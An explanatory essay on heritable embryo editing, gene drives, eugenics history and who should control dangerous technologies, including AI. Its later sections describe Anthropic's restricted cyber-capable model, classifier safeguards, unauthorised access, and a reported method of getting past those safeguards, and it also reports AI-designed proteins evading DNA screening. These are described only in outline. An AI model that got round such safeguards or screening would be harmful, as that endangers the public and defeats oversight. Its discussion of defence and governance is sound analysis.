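Most common diseases are polygenic, meaning many genes each change the risk a little. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated what would happen if doctors could change up to ten DNA variants in an embryo for each of several such diseases. They used studies comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people to choose the variants with the largest expected average benefit.

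| Disease | Assumed lifetime risk | Predicted risk after ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | under 0.6% |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | under 0.2% |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% |

Doctors could not change a polygenic trait by one standard deviation by testing embryos and choosing the best one, because they would need tens of thousands of embryos per couple.

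The predictions are so dramatic partly because of how geneticists model disease. They suppose that each person has a liability, the sum of all genetic and environmental influences, which follows a bell curve across the population. People whose liability exceeds a threshold T become ill. If edits lower a person's liability by d standard deviations, then

risk = 1 − Φ(T + d)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. For diabetes, a 10% risk puts T at about 1.28, and a fall to 0.2% corresponds to a d of about 1.6. If the edits worked only half as well, d would be 0.8 and the risk 1.9%. That is still far below 10%, but it is more than nine times the predicted figure.

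The edits could easily work less well than predicted, because few of the variants that cause common diseases are known for certain. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a study can flag a harmless variant that is near the one that causes the disease. Visscher and colleagues assumed that every variant on their lists was a true cause. When they assumed instead that the two most important variants for coronary disease were not true causes, the predicted reduction in risk fell from 32-fold to 9.5-fold.

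Side effects are the more serious problem. One gene often affects several traits, so a change that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. People with two copies of the APOE ε2 variant, which the model substitutes to prevent Alzheimer's disease, are more likely to develop a rare disorder of blood fats. Editing tools can also change DNA in the wrong place. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025), a reply in the same journal, argued that the technology offers uncertain benefits at considerable risk.

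Visscher and colleagues accept much of this. They say nobody can yet edit embryos on this scale and guess that it might become possible in about 30 years. By then new drugs might prevent the same diseases, or doctors might be able to edit the relevant cells in adults, who can decide for themselves. The figures are best read as an upper limit on what ten edits could do.

### Would the gap between people grow?

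Visscher and colleagues also modelled inequality in disease risk using the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same risk and approaches 1 when a few people carry nearly all of it. In their model, inequality rises as editing spreads and begins to fall only after more than half the population has edited genomes.

A simplified version with two groups shows why. In that case,

Gini = edited people's share of the population − their share of the cases

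With the predicted risks for diabetes, 10% without editing and 0.2% with it, the results are:

| Share of people edited | Cases per 1,000 people | Share of cases among the unedited | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | almost 100% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 51 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 12 | 85% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 3 | 34% | 0.33 |

The measure is near its worst when nine people in ten have edited genomes, but by then diabetes has fallen by almost 90% and nobody is more likely to get it than before. That is a welcome reduction in total illness, but it raises a concern about power, because most voters would no longer need treatment for diabetes and might stop wanting to pay for it. Having fewer patients can also leave more resources for each one, as happened in Cyprus after screening of prospective parents reduced the number of children born with beta thalassaemia.

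Inheritance would make Silver's two castes hard to sustain. In the model, an edited person has two protective copies of each variant. If that person has a child with someone who has none, the child inherits one copy of each. If that child also has children with someone who has none, those children inherit on average half of the remaining copies. A family could keep its advantage only by paying for editing again in each generation or by marrying into other edited families. This is possible, since rich and educated people tend to marry one another, but the classes would have to be socially separate before they could diverge biologically.

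Class already affects the body without gene editing. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that the richest 1% of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%.

Visscher and colleagues did not model intelligence, saying only that someone might one day use such editing to change it. Their figures for height suggest that this would be difficult. Researchers have linked about 12,000 places in the genome to height, and a typical variant adds a millimetre or less. If an embryo lacked one height-raising copy at each edited place, ten edits would add about a centimetre at most, and a hundred might add ten centimetres. The small effects are therefore reassuring only while embryologists cannot safely make many edits.

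The evidence on mental abilities is weaker. A 2022 study of three million people found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with years of schooling, most of them with a difference of less than two weeks each. Schooling is not the same as intelligence, and some of the association arises because parents pass on money and habits as well as genes. Present evidence therefore supports concern about unequal disease risk much better than it supports predictions of a more intelligent ruling class.

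Parents might still pay for an enhancement that barely works, and others might feel they had to follow. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that reluctant users are more likely than eager ones. He imagined a parent who has suffered racial discrimination being offered an edit that would lighten a child's skin. The parent might find the idea abhorrent yet feel that a responsible parent should accept. A right to refuse would not remove that pressure. Governments that dislike editing embryos for enhancement might also allow it for fear of falling behind other countries. In one international survey, 64% of respondents in India supported editing embryos for intelligence, far more than in any other country surveyed.

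### Deciding for someone who cannot answer

Fair access would not settle the objection that the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001). His concern was the relation between the people who choose a genome and the person who has to live with it.

Habermas held that people can treat one another as moral equals only if each can see themselves as the author of their own life. A child whose parents pushed her towards music can argue with them, rebel, or later come to understand the pressure and put it behind her. If they had instead edited her genes for musical talent, their intention would be built into her body without her ever having had a chance to respond to it, and she could never relate to them as an equal. He made an exception for editing that prevents severe disease, because parents can reasonably presume that the child would have agreed to it.

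Critics reply that upbringing can be just as hard to undo. Nobody chooses their first language, and a child who practises the violin for hours a day from the age of four may be unable to recover what she missed. Genes also leave room for choice, since a person can refuse to use an edited talent. Even without editing, people don't choose their own genomes, because chance decides them.

Habermas answered that chance is not another person, so an unedited child is not subject to anyone's design. This is a real difference in the relationship between parent and child, but it does not show that the edited child is less free. Two children with exactly the same genome, one by luck and one by design, would have the same abilities and options. The designed child may suffer more from her parents' expectations, but that harm would come from how they treat her after birth.

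His argument is more persuasive when an edit narrows a child's life to suit a parent's plan. Lower cholesterol is useful for nearly any life a child might choose, but a body built for one sport is not. *From Chance to Choice* similarly asks parents to protect a child's right to an open future. But even a useful edit gives parents an unusual kind of power, because the edit also passes to grandchildren they will never meet.

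### When states decided who could have children

Governments controlled heredity far more harshly long before anyone could edit a gene. Supporters of the eugenics movement, which began in Victorian Britain, wanted to improve the population by influencing who had children. Some encouraged people they considered superior to have more children, while others persuaded governments to stop people they considered inferior from having any.

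Indiana passed the first law for compulsory sterilisation in 1907, and more than 30 American states eventually had one. Virginia's law reached the Supreme Court in the case of Carrie Buck, a young woman whom officials had put in an institution as "feeble-minded" after she became pregnant. She said a relative of her foster parents had raped her. The lawyer assigned to defend her had once helped run the institution, and he called no witnesses. A social worker testified that Buck's baby looked "not quite normal", which helped the state argue that the condition ran in the family, though the daughter later made the school honour roll. In 1927 the court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one, and a doctor sterilised her that October.

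American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany passed a sterilisation law in 1933, set up special courts to apply it and sterilised about 400,000 people. It later murdered disabled people in large numbers. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 people between the 1930s and the 1970s. Many of them formally agreed, but some did so because officials made sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or getting an abortion.

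Visscher and colleagues suggest that polygenic editing could revive eugenics if undemocratic states used it. But democracies have practiced eugenics too. Sweden was a democracy, and elected legislatures passed the eugenics laws in American states. The victims were mainly people with little political power, such as the poor, the disabled and minorities, and courts often failed to protect them.

These governments needed surgeons, institutions and the authority to label people unfit, but they had no accurate genetics. Editing would add the power to choose what kind of children people have. Forcing it on large numbers of people would be harder than sterilising them, because a state would have to put women through hormone injections and the surgical removal of eggs, whereas sterilisation takes one operation. Indirect pressure seems easier. A government or insurer could offer editing as a choice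 and then refuse to support disabled children whose parents had declined it.

### Who is trying to edit embryos in 2026

A scientist with a small team, not a state, started the first pregnancies with edited embryos. The scientist, He Jiankui, recruited Chinese couples in which the father had HIV, and tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Clinics could already prevent fathers from infecting their children by washing the sperm, so the babies did not need the edit. Its side effects are also uncertain, and people who naturally lack a working CCR5 gene seem more vulnerable to severe illness from West Nile virus.

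He Jiankui's consent form described the experiment as an AIDS vaccine project. Three children were born, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The case shows how much power a researcher can have over parents who want a child and depend on him to explain the risks, and over the children, who have no say.

Private companies have since taken up the idea. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that two of the three best-known start-ups have closed. Bootstrap Bio, which had advertised the prospect of "smart genes", ran out of money in late 2025. Manhattan Genomics lasted about four months before its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and only on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026), in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, says Origin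 Genomics aims to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

The third, Preventive, has $30 million from investors including Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband, Oliver Mulherin. Preventive promises to publish all its findings and to avoid clinical trials until the technology is proven safe, according to Business Standard (2025). In the same article, the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely said that the balance of risk and benefit "sucks at this point".

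Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because most can use IVF and choose an embryo without the faulty gene. Editing would help couples whose embryos would all inherit the condition. According to a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to such couples. American and British science academies estimated in a report that up to 200 couples in India would be certain to pass on beta thalassaemia, and that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may have embryos that would all carry sickle cell mutations.

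These figures give investors a reason to want wider uses. The patients with the greatest need live mainly in places where few could pay, while most American parents who could pay have an alternative. Max Berry, co-founder of another company, openly drew this conclusion at a 2025 meeting in California, where his slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement", according to Undark.

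Gene-editing methods are improving. In June 2026 a group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported using base editing, a newer method that avoids cutting both strands of DNA, in human embryos. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, acknowledged that the method was relatively efficient. One of the targets was a gene that regulates cholesterol. Scientific American reported that scientists worry the United States is becoming more accepting of enhancement.

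Embryologists still cannot reliably check their edits before a pregnancy. A gene-editing tool may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, producing a mosaic. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing. Egli's team got enough DNA for a detailed analysis by growing stem cells from edited embryos, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair*. That method works for research, but not for an embryo intended to become a child.

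### What the law allows

A survey led by the philosopher Françoise Baylis in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it. The rules differ in how firmly they bind:

| Country | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Research on edited embryos |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Blocked, because Congress forbids the FDA to consider applications | Legal with private money in many states; no federal funding |
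| United Kingdom | Illegal | Legal with a licence, for up to 14 days after fertilisation |
| China | A crime since 2021, with up to seven years in prison | Legal within limits, for up to 14 days |
| Germany | A crime, with up to five years in prison | Effectively prohibited |

In Europe, the Oviedo Convention also bars its roughly 30 member countries from making genetic changes intended to be inherited, though neither Britain nor Germany has joined. British researchers can do a good deal without starting a pregnancy. Newcastle University's *Base editing reveals role of master gene* (2026) describes how an international team used base editing to show that embryos need a gene called NANOG to form the future body.

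The American ban is the easiest to remove. Congress has attached its roughly 100 words to spending bills each year for about a decade, so the ban would lapse if legislators left it out. Manhattan Genomics had said it was lobbying to revise the ban. The Broad Institute adds a private barrier, since its written licences for CRISPR, including base editing and the related method of prime editing, forbid changes to the human germline.

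A company could also go abroad. Undark reports that Bootstrap Bio considered trials of gene editing in adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras, and that Preventive considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. National bans do little to protect people if wealthy customers can travel, and the child would return home with the edit regardless of the law there.

Companies sometimes cite opinion polls as permission. In a 2020 survey by the Pew Research Center, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth. But majorities in 16 of them also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. It is unclear from these results what the public would accept, and they don't give any company the authority to decide.

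### Who can consent to a gene drive?

A gene drive that alters mosquitoes affects a whole village, so residents can't each accept or refuse it as patients can with a gene therapy. If every villager had a veto, one person could deny protection from malaria to all the others. Even if each of 1,000 residents independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 37%. If a majority decided, the minority would have to live with the altered mosquitoes.

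Not using gene drives also affects people who never agreed to that choice. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. A gene drive that made female mosquitoes infertile, or made mosquitoes unable to carry the parasite, could reach remote places that bed nets and clinics do not.

Target Malaria, a research consortium led from Imperial College London, spent more than a decade preparing for such a drive in Burkina Faso. Most of its money came from the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. Local scientists ran the work and planned to move in stages. In 2019 they released genetically modified sterile male mosquitoes, which could not spread a gene, near the village of Bana. They asked individuals to consent to activities in their homes, and asked the community as a whole to agree to the release. Opponents argued that villagers could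 not give informed consent to a project whose final stage was still uncertain and whose funders were far away.

On 11 August 2025 the team released a second strain in the village of Souroukoudingan. These males fathered mostly sons but carried no gene drive. National regulators had approved the release, but within days the authorities sealed the project's facilities. On 22 August the government ended all of the project's work in the country and ordered the remaining samples destroyed.

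The government's decision showed that foreign money had not bought control over the country's environment. It is weaker evidence that communities had a say, because Burkina Faso's rulers took power in a military coup in 2022 and villagers had no vote on funding the project or stopping it. Souroukoudingan had accepted the release. Neither the funders nor the government would have faced an election over the result.

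More local ownership could reduce part of the imbalance. In December 2025, researchers in Tanzania working with Imperial College reported that they had engineered mosquitoes in a secure local laboratory, and that these mosquitoes could become part of a gene drive. Tanzanian scientists would know the technology and could judge its risks themselves, although scientists do not speak for everyone a release would affect.

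Campaigners have tried to secure a worldwide moratorium on gene drives through the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty whose members normally decide by consensus. Legal Planet's *No Restrictive Language on Gene Drives* (2018) recounts how African states persuaded the other members at the 2018 conference to reject language resembling a moratorium. *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees On Precautionary Approach To Synthetic Biology* (Saez, 2018) reports that groups that had wanted a moratorium still welcomed the decision.

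Both sides could claim success because the decision in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* asks for caution without forbidding anything. It calls for research and case-by-case risk assessment before anyone considers a release. It also asks governments to seek the free, prior and informed consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate", which lets each government decide when to seek it.

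In 2024 the members adopted detailed guidance on assessing the risks of gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *Outcome Statement* (2024) called this a turning point, but the guidance is voluntary. The next conference, in Yerevan in October 2026, made further decisions about synthetic biology and assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026).

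In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a proposed moratorium on genetically engineering wild species. The moratorium would not have bound any government.

African states had good reason to resist a ban that would have affected mainly their own citizens, since few of the countries pressing for caution have much malaria. But leaving the decision to each government creates another inequality, between the country that releases a gene drive and its neighbours. Burkina Faso borders six other countries. Under the convention's biosafety rules, a government must warn its neighbours if a release is likely to send harmful organisms across the border, but the neighbours cannot veto the release.

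## Is it safer for these tools to be held by few or by many?

One reason to limit access to these tools is that a few users could do great harm. For example, a gene drive released by one laboratory could cross borders. But limiting access also gives a few people power over everyone else, such as a president with an army of obedient machines, which is a reason to spread control more widely.

Any plan for controlling AI or gene editing has to account for the harm that could come from a single bad user of the tool and from a single bad holder, meaning someone who decides who else may use it.

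### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asked what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to keep the discovery secret, but other scientists would rediscover it, and closing physics departments would make people wonder why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. After a few cities had been destroyed, citizens might accept informers, raids on homes and constant monitoring. Bostrom thought it was lucky that real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched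 uranium, which are hard to produce.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless one of three conditions changes. The conditions are that states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, that no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and that people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

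The number of users matters because one may be enough. If each of N people has an independent probability p of using a weapon, then

chance that someone uses it = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Bostrom thought it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could. If the rate is exactly one in a million, the chance that at least one person with access to the tools would do so is 0.1% when 1,000 people have access, 63% when a million do and almost 100% when ten million do.

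His general remedy is surveillance good enough to catch every attempt. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI monitors the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculated that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The reasoning resembles Ayres's warning about plutonium, but it applies to all of daily life rather than to one guarded material.

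This remedy does badly on the second test. Bostrom accepted that such a system could protect a despot from rebellion, and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He suggested requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone can use the system. He also described a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state attacks first. Restricting that weapon to governments would not help, because the danger comes from governments.

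The more likely a black ball is, the more surveillance the argument can justify. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, Hanson (2018) doubted that the world was becoming more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. The case of Aum Shinrikyo gives him some support. The Japanese cult had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill on a large scale, but its attempts at biological weapons in the 1990s failed. The formula treats everyone with access as capable, but most people who want to cause a catastrophe lack the skill. Their lack of skill is less reassuring if AI can make up for some of it.

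### Catastrophe or surveillance

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thinks the black balls may already be in sight. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), he and Bhaskar argue that useful technologies nearly always get cheaper and spread, and that AI and synthetic biology, the design and engineering of organisms, speed each other up. Suleyman recalls a seminar at which a professor warned that falling prices for DNA-writing machines could let one person start a devastating pandemic. The other guests raised objections.

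Suleyman and Bhaskar also fear that governments frightened of engineered pandemics or automated cyberattacks may watch everyone all the time. They reject giving up the technologies because they think societies that stop innovating lose the capacity to solve their problems. They look for a "narrow path" between catastrophe and techno-authoritarian rule. They would stay on it through containment, meaning technical, social and legal controls that can limit a technology or even shut it down.

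Reviewers of *The Coming Wave* disagreed about how serious the threat is and how to contain it. Worley, writing for the US Air Force's university press, thought the book overstated the threat and neglected the possibility that societies would adapt gradually. He called most of its ten steps towards containment "grandiose and largely unattainable". Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming Wave*, accepted the danger but objected to relying on nation-states. They argued that if almost anyone can eventually use an American or Chinese advance, no single state can contain it, so states would have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate.

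In *Containing AI In Open Societies*, Gardels pointed out that when technologies spread power among millions of people, they also weaken the authority of any government that tries to restrain them, which makes containment even harder. He concluded that both the giant companies and the scattered groups need checks, and that repairing democratic institutions has to come first.

Worley's criticism is fair if containment means stopping a technology from spreading at all. Delaying its spread is a more modest aim, which Anthropic pursued in 2026.

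### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working attacks on them. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic decided against a general release and offered the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software.

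Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Seven were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network-equipment maker Cisco. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

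Anthropic chose the members. It had good reason to start with these companies, because billions of people depend on their software. But all eleven partners were American, and Amazon and Google were also Anthropic's investors and suppliers. If Anthropic left out a rival of one of these companies, the rival had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

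White House officials soon opposed a plan to admit about 70 more companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. They had security concerns, and reportedly also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute. The company told Axios, in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that compute was not a constraint. On 2 June, after weeks of talks with the government, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

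Fortune (2026) reported in April that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model despite the restrictions.

The case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on how dangerous the model was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing attacks that exploit known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

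The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average, but the free credits had also led people to search much harder. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that the new one's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

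### What the general release changed

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a new restricted version. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked what users asked Fable 5 and passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards.

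A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had strong enough safeguards for such a release. The company may have finished its tests in between, but outsiders could not judge whether the safeguards or the standard had changed. This is a weakness of leaving the decision to a holder that also profits from a release.

The restricted release gave defenders time. How much that was worth depends on how fast they could repair their software. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open after a head start of T months is

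share = (½)^(T/h)

A two-month head start leaves a quarter of the flaws unrepaired if their number halves every month, but 79% if it halves every six months. Anthropic identified checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the bottleneck, and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools, but Project Glasswing had reached about 200.

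Then, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order gave no details and appeared to respond to a narrow method of getting past the safeguards. According to the statement, this method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

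Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that the shutdown frustrated customers in the security industry. So an order meant to stop attackers also took a tool away from defenders. In late June officials let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. Anthropic promised to give the government future models for testing before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

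By late 2026 Anthropic had made the division permanent. In October it opened a programme that lets security teams apply for three levels of access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted security and life-science organisations, with the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. The company now mainly restricts the kinds of help each customer can get, rather than access to the model itself. This spreads most of the benefits widely, but the company still decides who counts as a legitimate defender.

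### Checking orders for DNA

In biology the nearest equivalent is screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers want before they ship it. In outline it has three steps:

1. The company confirms who the customer is and whether they have a plausible reason to buy DNA.
2. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If the software finds a match, a trained person looks at the order and may ask about its purpose, refuse it or alert the authorities.

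Screening limits the building of dangerous agents but not ordinary gene editing. It would not normally flag a CRISPR guide for a human or crop gene.

American law restricts who may possess certain pathogens, and the DNA that can produce infectious forms of some viruses, but it does not require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen every order. Many of the largest suppliers promise to screen as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which scientists with federal research money would buy only from companies that screen. The framework applied to the scientists, so a company that sold only to private customers could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, a deadline they missed.

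Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which will not be binding unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Much of the world's screening therefore depends on companies' own promises. Voluntary screening puts the most careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for staff and lose some orders while careless suppliers save money.

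AI design tools cause a different problem, because they can design proteins that may function like known threats but have unfamiliar sequences. Screening software has mostly looked for resemblance to known threats. In a 2025 *Science* article, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design tens of thousands of altered versions of harmful proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. After developers updated the programs, the new versions caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would have worked is unknown.

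The researchers warned the developers before publishing and had a non-profit decide who could see the sensitive data. Like Project Glasswing, this gave defenders a head start. In the longer run, screening programs will have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles, and AI can help with that too.

Screening DNA orders gives suppliers little power to abuse. If one supplier refuses a legitimate scientist, the scientist can go to another. The main danger is that suppliers see confidential designs. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Kevin Esvelt helped to create, encrypts each sequence so that its operators can check it without reading it. Bostrom proposes that a few closely monitored companies supply DNA, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. This would catch more bad users but give those companies much more power over research.

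### Five ways to hold a dangerous technology

The main proposals do well on different tests:

| Proposal | What one bad user could do | What one bad holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | Use the full capability, with any safeguards removed | Very little, since nobody can withdraw the copies |
| Defensive technology first | Less damage, if the defences work | Little, since most defences give nobody power over others |
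| Licensed access | Little, unless they get a licence or steal access | Favour allies and exclude critics |
| One public or international project | Very little, if security holds | Dominate everyone else |
| Several holders who check one another | Exploit the least careful holder | Little, unless the holders collude |

Supporters of open release point out that it lets independent researchers inspect a model and lets small companies compete. It also protects users from sudden decisions to withdraw a model. Anyone who relied on a downloaded model in June 2026 could have kept working through Fable's shutdown. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics should measure an open model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. By that measure, withholding a model that offers attackers nothing new would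 prevent little harm.

But marginal risk varies by model, and a developer has to judge it before publishing weights that it can never recall. An open release of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers its new hacking ability on the same day as defenders. Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by some months, so releasing the weights after defenders have had time to prepare could bring many of the same benefits with less risk.

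Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for defensive technology in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". He wanted inventors to speed up work on technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and software that can be mathematically proved secure. Communities that can defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector. The proposal does well on both tests, but only where a defence exists. Bostrom noted that there may be none against nuclear weapons. Filtering the air in millions of buildings would also take years, and people might not pay for protection against a pandemic that has not happened.

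Licensing can start much sooner. Its success depends on who grants the licences and what an applicant can do after a refusal. Anthropic could exclude a security company for commercial reasons, and a government could exclude one for criticising the president, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests. Published criteria, a right of appeal and a licensing body that does not sell the product would help, but they would slow decisions. Licensing also tends to favour large organisations that can afford the paperwork.

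A single public project would end the race between companies and leave fewer places to steal a model from. One precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to place dangerous atomic work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to develop AI as capable as people. That project would be national, so its leaders would answer to one government at most.

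Forethought's essay "Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?" tentatively argues against a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power. That objection is persuasive if one president controls the project, but weaker if several democracies govern it jointly. However, those governments would have to agree before one of them gained a decisive lead, and whichever country was ahead would have the least reason to sign.

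Spreading control among several holders can mean two opposite things. If five laboratories each own a dangerous model, any one of them can misuse or lose it. If five bodies each hold a key to one system, none can act alone. Suppose each key-holder has an independent 10% chance of turning bad. The result depends on how many keys the system needs:

| Keys needed out of five | Chance that bad holders can use the system | Chance that bad holders can block it |
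|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys protects fairly well against both abuse and paralysis. Buterin suggested something similar in 2025 as an emergency brake. The most powerful AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies, and the approval would cover either every chip or none, so nobody could use it to punish one country. The key holders must be independent, because five officials appointed by the same president give no more protection than one. Using several suppliers of military AI to prevent a coup raises the same difficulty.

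### Defence and attack, software and cells

In computing, the same skill often serves defence and attack, since a company can repair a flaw in its own program unless a criminal finds it first and breaks in. But a repair can reach millions of computers within days. This is a reason to give many people the means to find and fix flaws while limiting the ability to write working attacks. Epoch AI distinguishes between these two abilities, which suggests that developers can partly separate them. The separation is imperfect because defenders write test attacks to confirm that a flaw is real, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

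A head start of a few weeks would be worth much less against a new disease than against a software flaw, because software can be updated overnight, while vaccines take months to develop and longer to distribute. Defence and attack are also easier to tell apart in biology. An air filter is no use as a weapon, so anyone can safely have one. Detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous has far fewer legitimate users, so restricting it harms the public less.

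Most gene editing can do only limited harm. A faulty edit to a patient's blood cells harms one person, and a poor edit to a crop costs a breeder money. If many hospitals and breeders can do this work under ordinary safety rules, a bad user is unlikely to harm many people, and a few companies can't decide who gets treated. The case for tight control is much stronger for things that spread by themselves, such as pathogens and gene drives.

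Frontier AI is harder to divide in this way, because the same weights can help a doctor, a programmer and a hacker. It also gives its holder more power than a gene-editing patent does. A patent holder can charge high prices or refuse a licence, but cannot use the patent to watch a population or replace an army. Misuse by either users or holders is therefore more dangerous with frontier AI than with most gene editing. This favours wide access to models whose misuse defenders can handle. For the few models whose misuse they cannot handle, it favours shared control, with several parties having to approve their use.
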